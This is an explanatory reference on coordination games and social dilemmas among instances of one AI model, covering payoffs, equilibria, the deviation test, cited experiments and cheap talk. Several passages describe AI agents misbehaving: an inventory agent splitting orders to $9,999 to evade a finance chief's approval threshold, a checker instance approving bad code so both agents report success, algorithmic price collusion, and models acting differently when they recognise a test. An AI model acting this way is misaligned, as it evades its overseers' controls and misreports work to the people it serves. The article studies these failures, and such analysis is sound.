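# Coordination games and social dilemmas among instances of one AI model

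## Agents, the people they act for, and the games between them

When several copies of one AI model work at the same time, each acts without fully knowing what the others are doing, and its results depend partly on what they do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on one another, sorts such situations by how far the parties' aims agree. In a coordination game, the parties mainly need their choices to fit together. In a social dilemma, each party does better by shirking a joint effort or taking more than its share, but all end up worse off if everyone does so. Copies of one model can face either problem, depending on what people have asked each copy to do.

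An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and *context*. The context is the text the instance has to work from, such as a conversation, the files it has opened and the messages it has received. Instances of one model share the same weights, which are the numbers set during training. What one instance reads reaches another only through a message or a shared file. An *agent* is an instance that takes actions, such as editing files or running programs, towards a goal.

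*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running one model and sharing a database reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Smaller teams are an ordinary product feature. In the coding tool Claude Code, a lead agent can hand research, debugging and building to teammates that work in parallel (Osmani, 2026, *Claude Code Swarms*).

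Suppose a software company assigns ten instances of one model to fix its open bugs. The company wants all the bugs fixed and does not care which instance fixes which. Two instances may still fix the same bug or make incompatible changes to the code, but no instance gains from another's failure.

Suppose ten researchers share one monthly budget of tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies measure the use of their models. Each researcher asks a separate instance of the same model to do their own analysis. Any tokens one instance uses are unavailable to the other nine.

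Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use *principal* for the person, group or other body an agent acts for. The bug-fixing team has one principal, while the budget-sharing instances have ten, one for each researcher. Even if all ten researchers typed "finish my analysis", their instances would have different goals, because each researcher has a different analysis. Hammond and colleagues warn against confusing symmetric goals with identical ones. Goals are symmetric when two agents each want a prize that only one can win, and identical when the agents are on a team that wins or loses together. Only agents with identical goals play a *common-interest game*, in which all agents rank the outcomes the same way.

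### Payoffs and equilibria

A *payoff* is a number that measures how well an outcome meets the goal an agent is serving. For the bug-fixing team, it could be the number of bugs fixed, which is the same for all ten instances. For an instance drawing on the shared budget, it could be the fraction of its own researcher's analysis that gets finished.

The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma need not reflect selfish goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) says that agents who each rationally pursue their goals, whatever those goals are, may all achieve less than if they had not done so. Assistants can therefore face a dilemma even when each is wholly devoted to its user.

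Payoffs alone do not determine what anyone will do. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980), a review of the psychological research, separates the outward payoffs of a situation from the "utilities" that drive a person's choice, which include altruism, social norms and conscience. Many people would not rob a bank even if they were sure of getting away with it. Similarly, an AI instance's instructions could concern only one researcher, while its training inclines it to leave something for the other nine. Experiments are needed to find out how instances behave in a given game.

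An *equilibrium* (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. In the notation of Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write $s_i$ for agent *i*'s choice, $s_{-i}$ for everyone else's choices and $u_i$ for agent *i*'s payoff. The choices $s^*$ form an equilibrium if

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*)$$

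for every agent *i* and every alternative $s_i$. The same comparison underlies the deviation test, which asks whether an agent would do better by breaking an agreed plan alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody. It is only stable.

### Six games for two agents

In the tables below, one agent picks a row and the other simultaneously picks a column. The first number in each cell is the row agent's payoff.

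Matching is the simplest coordination game. For example, two instances that each write half of a program must store dates in the same format, but it doesn't matter which format they choose.

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| **Format A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Format B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching cells are equilibria and equally good, so the payoffs give no reason to pick one over the other. The bug-fixing team has the opposite problem, in which the agents score by choosing differently. Formally, this is the same game with the columns swapped, but it can be much harder for copies of one model, because copies that reason alike from the same bug list tend to start on the same bug.

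The battle of the sexes adds a disagreement over which outcome to coordinate on. Textbooks now often call it "Bach or Stravinsky", as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) does. The payoffs here come from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026).

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

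Both agents prefer any concert together to none, but each has a favourite. What makes the game hard is deciding who gives way.

In the stag hunt, two hunters who have lost sight of each other must each choose between waiting for a stag, which takes two to catch, and settling for a hare. The payoffs are again from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*.

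| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both hunters most prefer to hunt stag together, and doing so is an equilibrium, but hunting stag is risky. If *p* is the chance that the partner hunts stag, hunting stag is worth 4*p* on average and hunting hare is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Stag is the better choice only when *p* is above two thirds, so moderate doubt about the partner is enough to make both hunters choose hare.

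Chicken is the game of two drivers heading straight at each other.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Straight** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to be the one who holds firm, but if both do, they get the worst outcome. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one driver swerves, and each driver prefers a different one.

The prisoner's dilemma has four payoffs: the temptation to defect (*T* = 5), the reward for mutual cooperation (*R* = 3), the punishment for mutual defection (*P* = 1) and the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (*S* = 0).

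| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. It is therefore better whatever the other agent does (game theorists say that it *dominates*), and two agents who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The table differs from the one for chicken only in that the two lowest payoffs, 0 and 1, are swapped, which removes any reason to give way to a defector.

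With more than two agents, the harm from one agent's defection spreads across the group. Dawes gives a numerical version of the biologist Garrett Hardin's overgrazed common. Ten herdsmen graze one bull each, and every bull weighs 1,000 pounds. One herdsman adds an eleventh bull, the grass runs short, and each bull's weight falls to 900 pounds. That herdsman has 1,800 pounds of cattle, a gain of 800. The other nine have lost 100 pounds each, and the whole herd weighs 100 pounds less. A shared token budget can work the same way if an instance gets the full benefit of an extra analysis but bears only a tenth of the resulting shortage.

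The last type is the *constant-sum* game, in which the payoffs in every cell add up to the same total. One agent's gain is always the other's loss, so the game is a *pure conflict*. In matching pennies, for example, one agent wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

An opponent can exploit any predictable choice, so the only equilibrium is for both agents to choose between the two options at random, with equal probability. No agreement would be better for both agents.

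Most real situations lie between matching and matching pennies. Game theorists call a game *mixed-motive* if the agents' interests partly agree and partly clash, as they do in four of the six games here. Hao and colleagues model the mixture with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. An agent's payoff is $\alpha$ times its private payoff plus $(1-\alpha)$ times a payoff that the whole team shares. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if the team's payoff is the average of the two private payoffs, defecting still dominates while $\alpha$ is above 0.6. Between 0.2 and 0.6, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other, so the game is chicken. Below 0.2, cooperating is best whatever the other agent does. The same two instances with the same shared resource can therefore be in three different games, depending on how much weight their instructions give to the group.

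### Playing against a copy

Standard game theory treats the other player's choice as independent of one's own. That assumption is doubtful for two instances of one model, and philosophers disagree about what follows. If a copy makes the same choice with probability *p*, then in the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that cooperates can expect 3*p*, and an agent that defects can expect 5(1 − *p*) + *p* = 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *p* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets this argument beside the reply that one agent's choice does not *cause* the other's, so defecting still gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does.

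In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had independent copies of 13 models play single-round games without exchanging messages. They told each copy that its counterpart was running the same model and asked it to maximise its own reward. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna did nearly as well in four kinds but scored only 0.47 to 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, the battle of the sexes and a public goods game, where contributing helps everyone but lowers the contributor's own reward.

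The small open-weight models did tolerably well when the copies had to match. When they had to differ, several scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute this to symmetry: identical reasoning helps copies converge but gives them no way to choose different options. They did not test the two stronger models in groups of four to six agents because of the cost. In groups of that size, nearly all the open-weight models' scores fell below the equilibrium benchmark once each agent had three options instead of two. This is discouraging for a team of ten, though the result comes from weak models that could not talk to each other.

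### Two meanings of "social dilemma"

Authors define social dilemmas differently. Dawes requires that each individual get a higher payoff for defecting than for cooperating, whatever the others do, and that everyone be better off if all cooperate than if all defect. Both conditions compare an individual's payoffs only with that same individual's other payoffs, so applying them doesn't require weighing one researcher's loss against another's gain. The prisoner's dilemma meets both conditions. The stag hunt does not, because hunting stag yields a higher payoff (4 against 3) when the partner also hunts stag. Chicken does not either, because swerving yields a higher payoff (1 against 0) when the other driver goes straight.

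Other writers count a game as a social dilemma if players have some reason not to cooperate. The sociologist Peter Kollock (1998), in a review also titled *Social Dilemmas*, includes the stag hunt (which he calls the "assurance game") and chicken. Macy and Flache (2002), in *Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, also include both games and identify two reasons not to cooperate. Greed is a reason when exploiting a cooperator yields more than mutual cooperation (*T* > *R*), and fear is a reason when cooperating alone yields less than mutual defection (*P* > *S*). Chicken involves only greed, the stag hunt involves only fear, and the prisoner's dilemma involves both.

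Some papers define social dilemmas even more broadly. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* defines "generalized social dilemmas" by three properties: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, a lone defector gets more than the cooperator it faces, and each player prefers the other to cooperate. The harmony game meets this definition, although cooperating is the best choice there whatever the other player does. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), an experiment with language-model agents, also counts the harmony game as a social dilemma.

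This reference uses "social dilemma" in Dawes's narrow sense, because using the term for both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma would hide a difference in motive. Two hunters who have agreed on the stag, and trust each other to understand the agreement, have no motive to break it, whereas two agents in a prisoner's dilemma have a motive to break any agreement they make. The stag hunt, chicken and the battle of the sexes are mixed-motive games, but they also count here as *coordination games*, meaning games with several equilibria in which agents need matching or complementary choices.

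### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of AI agents, starting with whether people want the agents to cooperate. If people do, the failure is *miscoordination* when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together, and *conflict* when agents with partly different goals reach one outcome although another would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. If people do not want the agents to cooperate, as with competing sellers, cooperation is itself the failure and is called *collusion*.

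| Game | The agents' goals | Failure, if cooperation is wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Identical | Miscoordination: the choices differ |
| Battle of the sexes | Mixed | Conflict: each insists on its favourite |
| Stag hunt | Mixed, with a shared favourite | Conflict: at least one agent hunts hare |
| Chicken | Mixed | Conflict: both go straight |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Mixed | Conflict: both defect |
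| Constant-sum | Opposed | None: no outcome is better for both |

"Conflict" is used broadly here and includes two polite agents who fail to agree on a concert. It excludes the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma in which one agent cooperates and the other exploits it, because any outcome better for the victim would be worse for the exploiter. The stag hunt is near the border between conflict and miscoordination, and Hammond and colleagues allow that miscoordination can also occur when goals are very similar but not identical.

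To illustrate miscoordination, they trained one version of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles and another to pull over to the left. Together the two versions failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, while the untrained base models failed in 2 of 40. Agents with the same background may therefore share a convention without having to work one out. For conflict they cite GovSim, a 2024 test in which language models fished a common lake, grazed a common pasture or managed pollution. Even the best models sustained the resource only 54% of the time. For collusion they point to German petrol stations, where margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms.

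Collusion can arise in any of the games, because it depends on what somebody outside the game wants. If the software company has one instance write code and another check it, the company wants the checker to object to bad work. A checker that approves everything so that both can report success is cooperating with the writer against the company's interests.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They do not expect conflict or collusion to fade, which more capable agents may make worse, because in those cases the agents' objectives are at odds with the outcome people want.

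## How to tell which kind of game a task is

Whether a group of instances risks miscoordination or conflict depends on the payoffs, which are rarely given in a task description. An analyst has to infer them from what people asked the agents to do, and the result depends partly on whose goals the analyst counts.

### Where an agent's payoffs come from

An agent's payoffs can come from its principal's interests, its written instructions, or dispositions the model acquired in training. These sources usually agree, but they can conflict even inside one company. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a retailer with two agents. One manages inventory and tries to keep every product in stock, while the other manages cash flow and tries to keep money from sitting in unsold goods. The inventory agent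 orders three months of spare stock, the cash-flow agent delays the orders, and the inventory agent starts marking every order "critical". The cash-flow agent then requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, and the inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts, runs short of some goods and overstocks others.

The two agents share a principal, the retailer, whose interests put them on one team, but their instructions put them in a mixed-motive game. The instructions predict the agents' behavior better than the retailer's interests do, but those interests are the better guide to a remedy. Nobody at the retailer wants this conflict, so the company can end it by giving both agents the goal of overall profit. If the agents worked for two different companies, rewording their instructions would not remove the clash of interests.

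Training can give an agent goals that its user never specified. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values the company intends Claude to have. Rewards during training can also push agents towards individual or team success. One user's agent may therefore give some weight to other people's results. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists this kind of altruism separately from alignment, which concerns whose values an agent serves. An assistant can be well aligned with one researcher and still differ from another assistant in how much it will give up for others.

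The sensible way to classify a task is to start with the instructions, read as the principal would read them. An agent's disposition should be counted in the payoffs only if it changes what the agent is trying to achieve. A disposition that only makes the agent clumsy, forgetful or easily distracted affects how well it plays but doesn't change the game.

### Why shared weights do not settle the matter

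Copies that all have the goal "my task gets done" each want a different outcome, as with the ten instances whose researchers all typed "finish my analysis". Philosophers call such a goal *agent-relative*. "The project succeeds" is a shared goal, because it picks out the same outcome whichever copy holds it. Replacing "my" and "I" with names helps tell the two apart. "Finish Ana's analysis" and "finish Ben's analysis" are different goals, while "release version 2 of the app" stays the same for every instance. The name comes from the instructions and context, which instances do not share, rather than from the weights.

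A model could regard every copy as itself, in which case "my task" would cover all of their tasks. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked five open-weight models whether another deployment with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences was the model itself, and fewer than 1% of the answers were yes. They then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues that defined "I" in a particular way. Versions trained to identify with their weights, their goal or their preferences answered yes 70%, 80% and 83% of the time, respectively, while versions trained to identify with a single running process never did. The first three kinds also approved of letting an identical deployment take over their work in 74% to 95% of answers, up from 47% before training.

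So training can change whether a model treats a copy as itself, but it does not give two assistants the same goals when they work for different users. The deployment in the question also shared the model's objective, which would not be true of these assistants. Under the goal-based definition in the training data, "you" are any system that pursues the same objective, so an assistant finishing somebody else's analysis would be a different individual.

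### Treating copies as one agent

The deviation test assumes that one agent can break the agreed plan *alone*, but the reasoning that leads one copy to break it may lead the others to break it too. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) represents this possibility with a number *b*, the chance that another agent makes the same switch. Its definition of a stable outcome is the ordinary Nash equilibrium when *b* is 0. When *b* is 1, the copies always switch together, so the stable outcome is whichever common choice is best for them all.

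Two agents plan to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, so each expects 3. If one switches outright to defecting, and the other has a chance *b* of making the same switch, the first expects *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 5 = 5 − 4*b*. This is more than 3 only if *b* is below one half. The break-even chance was 71% when a copy that failed to match would do the opposite. It is lower here because a copy that doesn't switch keeps cooperating, so an agent that sticks to the plan is sure to get 3.

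The main counterargument is that exact copies are rare in practice. Kundu and colleagues point out that two agents would need the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt to be exact copies. Two instances with different users already have different prompts. The result for *b* = 1 also assumes a symmetric game and compares only outcomes in which everyone does the same thing, so it doesn't help ten copies choose ten different bugs.

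Models differ in how much similarity affects their choices. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-round prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then gave each model a score for how similar it was to the other player. Six models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the similarity score was 80%, then fell back to zero at higher scores.

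In their written reasoning, the models cited their own payoff as a reason at every level of similarity and rarely cited the total for both players. The models that cooperated mostly did so because they expected the other player to match them, not because they had adopted its goal. Similarity therefore helps predict whether copies will keep to a plan, but the test should still treat the payoffs of instances with different users as separate. If one copy reads a message that the other has not seen, their reasoning may diverge, and the incentive to defect remains.

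### The deviation test, step by step

1. List the principals. An agent may have more than one. Anthropic, for example, counts itself, the operators who build on its models and the end users as Claude's principals.
2. List the outcomes that matter and rank them for each principal.
3. Find the plan that is best for the group.
4. Check that every principal prefers this plan to what would happen without coordination.
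5. Ask whether any agent would do better, by the goal it serves, if it alone broke the plan.
6. Ask whether the same agents will face the situation again.

Step 3 is easy if the payoffs have a common unit, such as money or hours saved. If they do not, it is enough to find a plan that cannot be made better for one principal without making it worse for another.

For step 5, Hao and colleagues define an agent's *deviation gain*, the most it can gain by changing its own behaviour while everyone else's stays fixed. For a plan $s^*$ it is

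$$\Delta_i = \max_{s_i} u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*) - u_i(s^*).$$

If the deviation gain is zero for every agent, the plan is an equilibrium. Once the agents know the plan and expect one another to follow it, none has a reason to break it.

The software company's ten bug-fixing instances are clearly playing a coordination game. The best plan gives each bug to one instance, and an instance that drops its own bug to work on another's lowers the payoff they all share.

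Suppose the main analyses of the ten researchers who share a token budget all fit within it. An extra analysis is worth 3 to the researcher who gets it, but the delays it causes lower every researcher's payoff by 1, including that researcher's. The best plan is for nobody to run extras, which gives everyone 0. Without coordination, all ten instances run one and everyone gets 3 − 10 = −7, so every researcher prefers the plan. But an instance that breaks the plan alone gets 3 − 1 = 2 for its researcher, a deviation gain of 2. Running an extra analysis adds the same 2 however many other instances run one, so the task is a social dilemma in Dawes's sense.

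A plan can fail step 5 even when the agents don't face a dilemma. In the game of chicken, the plan "both swerve" fails, but a plan in which only the first driver swerves is stable, though unequal. Before calling a situation a dilemma, one should therefore test other plans and check whether an agent does better by breaking the original plan no matter what the others do.

Step 4 can fail too. If two users want the same codebase moved to different programming languages, any completed migration will leave one of them with the wrong language, and that user may prefer to risk a conflict rather than accept it.

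The answers show which standard game a task is. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests built on game theory, describes most of these games by their equilibria in much the same way, but it leaves out pure conflict.

| What the test finds | Kind of game |
|---|---|
| All principals rank the outcomes identically | Common-interest game |
| The best plan is stable, but so is a safer and worse outcome | Stag hunt |
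| Several plans are stable, and the principals have different favourites | Battle of the sexes |
| The equal plan is unstable, and in the stable ones somebody gives way | Chicken |
| Breaking the plan pays whatever the others do, and all lose if all break it | Social dilemma |
| No plan is better for everyone | Pure conflict |

Repeating a task can turn a social dilemma into a coordination problem. Suppose the researchers share a budget every month, and that if one instance runs an extra analysis, the other nine run extras in every later month. Breaking the plan then gains an instance 2 once and loses it 7 in each later month. If *d* is the chance each month that another will follow, the expected loss is 7*d*/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 2 when *d* is above 2/9, or about 22%. Above that threshold, keeping to the plan is an equilibrium, but so is everyone running extras, and the instances have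 to coordinate on which of the two to expect.

This works only if the other instances notice the breach and remember it. An instance that starts each month with an empty context won't remember it, so it needs a shared log of who used what. The threat also weakens if everybody knows which month is the last, because nobody can punish a breach after that. In the ten-round games of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, stayed above 54% through the ninth, and never cooperated in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round.

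### How concern for the other agent changes the game

The test so far assumes that each agent cares only about its own principal. Suppose instead that each agent in the 5, 3, 1, 0 prisoner's dilemma adds *w* times the other agent's payoff to its own. The row agent's payoffs become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 3*w* | 5*w* |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 + *w* |

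If the other agent cooperates, cooperating is better when 3 + 3*w* > 5, which means *w* > 2/3. If the other agent defects, cooperating is better when 5*w* > 1 + *w*, which means *w* > 1/4.

When *w* is below 1/4, defecting is therefore better in both cases. Mutual cooperation still beats mutual defection, since 3 + 3*w* is more than 1 + *w*, so the game is still a social dilemma. Between 1/4 and 2/3, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other, and the game is chicken. Above 2/3, cooperating is best whatever the other agent does. At *w* = 1 both agents simply rank outcomes by the total, which makes it a common-interest game. (These are the same boundaries as *α* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.2 in the model of private and team payoffs, where the weight on the other agent's payoff, relative to one's own, works out at (1 − *α*)/(1 + *α*).)

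In the dilemma, both agents defect and the users get 1 each. In the chicken range, the stable outcomes give one user 5 and the other 0. Moderate mutual concern therefore raises the users' total from 2 to 5 but leaves one user worse off. The result is similar if only one agent has any concern for the other. An agent with *w* = 0.5 will cooperate with a partner that always defects, so its user gets 0 instead of the 1 that a selfish agent would have secured.

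The middle range can be a stag hunt instead of chicken. With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, the same algebra gives the same two boundaries in the opposite order. Cooperating with a cooperator becomes better above 1/4, but cooperating with a defector becomes better only above 2/3. Between those boundaries the agents are in a stag hunt, where cooperation needs trust as well as concern. In Macy and Flache's terms, concern for the other agent removed fear first in the original game, and here it removes greed first. *When Numbers Start Talking* sorts two-player games like these into the prisoner's dilemma, chicken, the stag hunt and the harmony game, in which cooperating is always best. Unless fear and greed disappear at exactly the same point, increasing concern takes a pair of agents out of the dilemma through either chicken or the stag hunt. Which one depends on the payoffs, so knowing how much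 the agents care about each other is not enough to tell.

### What a coordinator's success leaves open

Replacing the team with one agent that decides for everybody, and checking whether the results improve, may not show which kind of game a task is. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such a coordinator with teams in which each agent served one user, and the coordinator did better in all four environments. For example, when agents shared a token budget, a Claude Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for a team of Opus 5 agents that could message each other.

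The gap between the coordinator and the team does not show that the team's agents were selfish. A coordinator has no colleagues or rivals, so it avoids both miscoordination and conflict, and it may also just do the job better. In an environment where agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, Paliskara and colleagues gave the team firmer instructions, such as to book the visit before ending the call. The Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, even though each agent still served its own patient. Much of the gap between the coordinator and the original team seems to have come from agents that offered patients something other than the visit they needed.

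A successful remedy can also leave it unclear which kind of game a task is. When several users' agents had to merge code changes before a deadline, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's priority order did better than the coordinator. The order may have helped by giving them one plan to follow. They may also have taken it as an instruction to put the release ahead of their own users, which would have changed their payoffs.

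A more informative experiment would keep the agents' contexts separate and give them all the same goal. Any gap that remained would have to come from coordination or competence. If the gap closed, conflicting goals would be the more likely explanation.

### What behaviour leaves open

Agents' behavior doesn't reliably show which game they are playing either. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, 25 models received the same prompt for the same prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Someone who inferred the payoffs from the moves would have concluded that the models were playing different games.

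Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, tested whether an assigned identity can outweigh stated payoffs. Four agents running one model played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each chose once between two actions, such as polluting or producing cleanly, without seeing the others' choices. In 41 of the 53 scenarios, all four choosing the green action was an equilibrium. In the other 12, the equilibrium was what they call the Tragedy of the Commons, in which the industrialist pollutes, the government does not regulate, the activist does not campaign and the citizen buys cheap goods.

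The experiment varied whether agents received a persona, a short description of their role and motives, and whether they saw the full payoff table or had to infer the incentives from a story. Each model played every scenario five times under each of the four combinations. The table shows how often the agents reached an equilibrium in the 12 Tragedy scenarios.

| Model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs shown | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs shown |
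|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.7% | 0% | 6.7% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When given personas, none of the models reached the equilibrium, even with a complete payoff table. Nobody could have inferred the stated payoffs from their choices.

Identity may not have been the whole cause. The agents without personas were also told to reason by Nash equilibrium, so the comparison can't separate the effect of removing the persona from the effect of adding that instruction. Agents without personas also didn't always follow the payoffs they were shown. In the 41 green scenarios, showing the payoffs to Qwen2.5-32B agents without personas cut the rate of equilibrium play from 96.1% to 16.6%, though following the payoffs would have led them to an equilibrium there too. The measure is strict, because a run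 can fail if a single activist insists on campaigning. The models are also small and well behind current ones.

The personas also contained goals. The industrialist's persona included a preference for profitability and a warning that scandals could bring harsh regulation. An agent that produced cleanly might have been pursuing the goal in its persona instead of the one in the table. That would be a conflict between two sets of instructions, similar to the retailer's.

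One of the published payoff tables also shows why a scenario should be tested rather than classified by its name. The industrialist gets 15 in the "Tragedy" outcome and only 3 when everyone goes green. The green plan therefore fails step 4, because the industrialist does not prefer it to the uncoordinated result. Polluting earns the industrialist at least 9.5 whatever the others do, while clean production earns at most 3. The scenario is not a social dilemma by Dawes's definition, which requires that everyone be better off when all cooperate.

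Agents can fail to serve even a goal that nobody disputes. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose between roads. Adding a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip led the agents to crowd onto one road and leave the alternative nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. An observer who assumed that every agent had picked its fastest route would have wrongly concluded that the nearly empty road was slow.

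The Cooperative AI Foundation gives several reasons to doubt that agents' behaviour in simple games predicts their behaviour elsewhere. Models react to irrelevant changes in wording, have probably been trained on the classic games, and may act differently when they recognise a test. Some also pursue goals so weakly that their "cooperation" or "defection" doesn't show strategic intent. An agent that cooperates only because it hasn't noticed how to exploit its partner may stop once it becomes more capable.

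## What messages can settle and what they cannot

The deviation test shows which plans the agents have a reason to keep, and an obvious next step is to let the instances talk. In some games a single message is enough to settle what each agent will do, but in others the agents can promise each other the best outcome and still have a reason to break the promise.

### Why free messages can carry information

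*Cheap talk* is communication that binds nobody and has no direct effect on payoffs. For example, an instance can tell the others that it will leave the shared token budget alone, and it faces no penalty for breaking its word. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can still be useful. Listeners act on what they hear, and a listener who believes a lie may do something that hurts the liar too.

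In their example, a firm wants to give an able worker a demanding job and a less able worker an easy one, but only the worker knows their own ability. If each kind of worker is happier in the job that suits them, the worker has no reason to lie and the firm can believe what the worker says. If both kinds want the demanding job because it pays better, the firm learns nothing from a claim of high ability.

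Many cases lie in between. In a variant of a model that Crawford and Sobel published in 1982, the worker has ability *t* and wants the firm to believe that it is slightly higher, *t* + *b*. The firm can't solve the problem by subtracting *b* from every claim, because the worker would simply exaggerate more. Vague messages can still work, however. Suppose ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the worker says only "low" or "high". If the dividing line is *x*, the firm takes "low" to mean *x*/2 on average and "high" to mean (1 + *x*)/2. A worker exactly on the line must be indifferent between the two messages, so the belief that this worker wants, *x* + *b*, has to lie halfway between the two averages:

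$$x + b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{x}{2} + \tfrac{1+x}{2}\right), \quad \text{which gives} \quad x = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2b.$$

With *b* = 0.1, workers below 0.3 say "low" and the rest say "high". Nobody gains by lying, because the only possible exaggeration is too large. A worker with ability 0.2 would like the firm to believe 0.3, but the firm would take "high" to mean 0.65. Once *b* reaches 1/4, the dividing line falls to 0 and the message carries no information. The same logic applies to an instance that wants its user's job to look slightly more urgent than it is. Other instances may be able to believe "urgent" or "not urgent" even if they could not believe a score out of 100.

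There is always another equilibrium, in which listeners ignore every message and speakers therefore have no reason to send meaningful ones. Farrell and Rabin call this "babbling" and consider it absurd when the parties share a language and have no motive to lie. They argue that people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Copies of one model should find a shared meaning at least as easily as people do, since they learned the language from the same training. For messages to help, the copies must also read and act on them, which agents in real tasks do not always do.

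### Announcing what one will do

A message about intentions raises a further problem, because the speaker can do something else afterwards. Farrell and Rabin call such a message *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. A message is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. The table applies both tests to four of the earlier games, with the same payoffs.

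| Game and message | If the listener believes it, does keeping to it pay? | Would a speaker who plans otherwise want the listener to believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching: "I will use Format A" | Yes, 1 against 0 | No, it would get 0 instead of 1 |
| Battle of the sexes: "I will go to Bach" | Yes, 10 against 0 | No, it would get 0 instead of 7 |
| Stag hunt: "I will hunt stag" | Yes, 4 against 3 | Yes, it would get 3 instead of 2 |
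| Prisoner's dilemma: "I will cooperate" | No, defecting pays more whatever the listener does | Yes, it would get 5 instead of 1 if the listener cooperated in return |

In the matching game, one sentence from one agent is enough to coordinate, and so is one instance's announcement of which bug it will fix. But if two instances make announcements at the same moment, they may name the same bug. They then need some difference between them, such as an instance number, to decide which one chooses a different bug.

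The battle of the sexes is also easy when only one agent speaks, but that agent gets its favourite concert. Charness (2000) points out in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* that coordination is much harder when both speak at once. Farrell (1987) showed that talk can then produce partial coordination, but never complete coordination if there is any conflict between the agents' interests.

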